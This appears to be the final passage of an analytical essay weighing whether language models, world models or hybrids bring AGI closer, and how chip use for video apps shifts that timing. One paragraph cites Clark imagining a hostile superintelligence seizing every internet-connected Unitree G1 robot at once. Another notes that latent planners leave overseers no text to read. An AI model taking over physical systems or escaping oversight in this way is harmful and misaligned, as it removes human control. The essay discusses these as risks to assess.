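| Language models alone | Delays AGI by weeks at most, unless the money it earns buys more chips than it uses | Chips and revenue of popular video apps |
| World models alone | Brings AGI forward directly | Latent and action-conditioned models, especially published ones |
| A combination | Brings AGI forward wherever the world model is the weaker part | Links between the two, such as Gemini directing Genie 4 |

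If language models alone lead to dangerous AI, a video app is close to harmless and could even delay that outcome a little. World models could still make the outcome worse by helping AI control robots. An AI that acts only through computers depends on people to run power stations and chip factories, and capable robots would weaken that dependence. Clark raises a version of this worry about the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. Security researchers found that it reports its status to outside servers every five minutes without the owner's explicit consent, and Clark imagines a hostile superintelligence taking over every such robot at once. That scenario requires competent robots, which world-model research is trying to produce.

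If only world models can reach AGI, the argument for diverting chips reverses. Chips used for language models would be unavailable for the more dangerous work, and OpenAI's decision to favour coding tools over Sora would look like good news. But overseers would be badly prepared, because a latent planner produces no text for them to read. This scenario seems the least likely of the three. Even Google DeepMind, which has done as much as anyone to promote world models, doesn't rely on them alone.

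Companies are moving toward combining language models with world models. DeepMind calls hybrids of language models, code and pixel-level simulation a promising path, and regards its pairing of Genie with Gemini as an early step. If AGI comes from such hybrids, work on whichever part lags behind speeds it up the most. Weak world models don't seem to limit AI much on computer tasks, but they probably do in physical work, so a good simulator or a better world-action model would matter more there than another increase in a chatbot's test scores.

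The three roads in the table are not fully separate, because language models can do research on world models. If AGI does need a latent world model of LeCun's kind, agents that can finish a day or more of software work may help to build it sooner. LeCun would say that AGI still needs a few new concepts, which scaling up won't supply. He expects AI to work for scientists for a long time the way a PhD student works for an advisor, though he adds that such students sometimes have ideas the advisor hadn't thought of. Faster language models shorten all three roads unless he is right that new ideas are the bottleneck and that AI won't come up with them. In that case, using chips for video entertainment slows progress on all three roads a little, while using them for world-model research slows progress on the first and speeds it up on the other two.

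An ordinary video generator changes the date of AGI so little, in either direction, that an assessor can ignore the effect. For a world-model programme, the assessor should ask whether it gives language-model agents an ability they lack and whether rivals will be able to copy it. The company's alternative use for the chips also matters, but companies seldom disclose this, and OpenAI did so only when it closed Sora.
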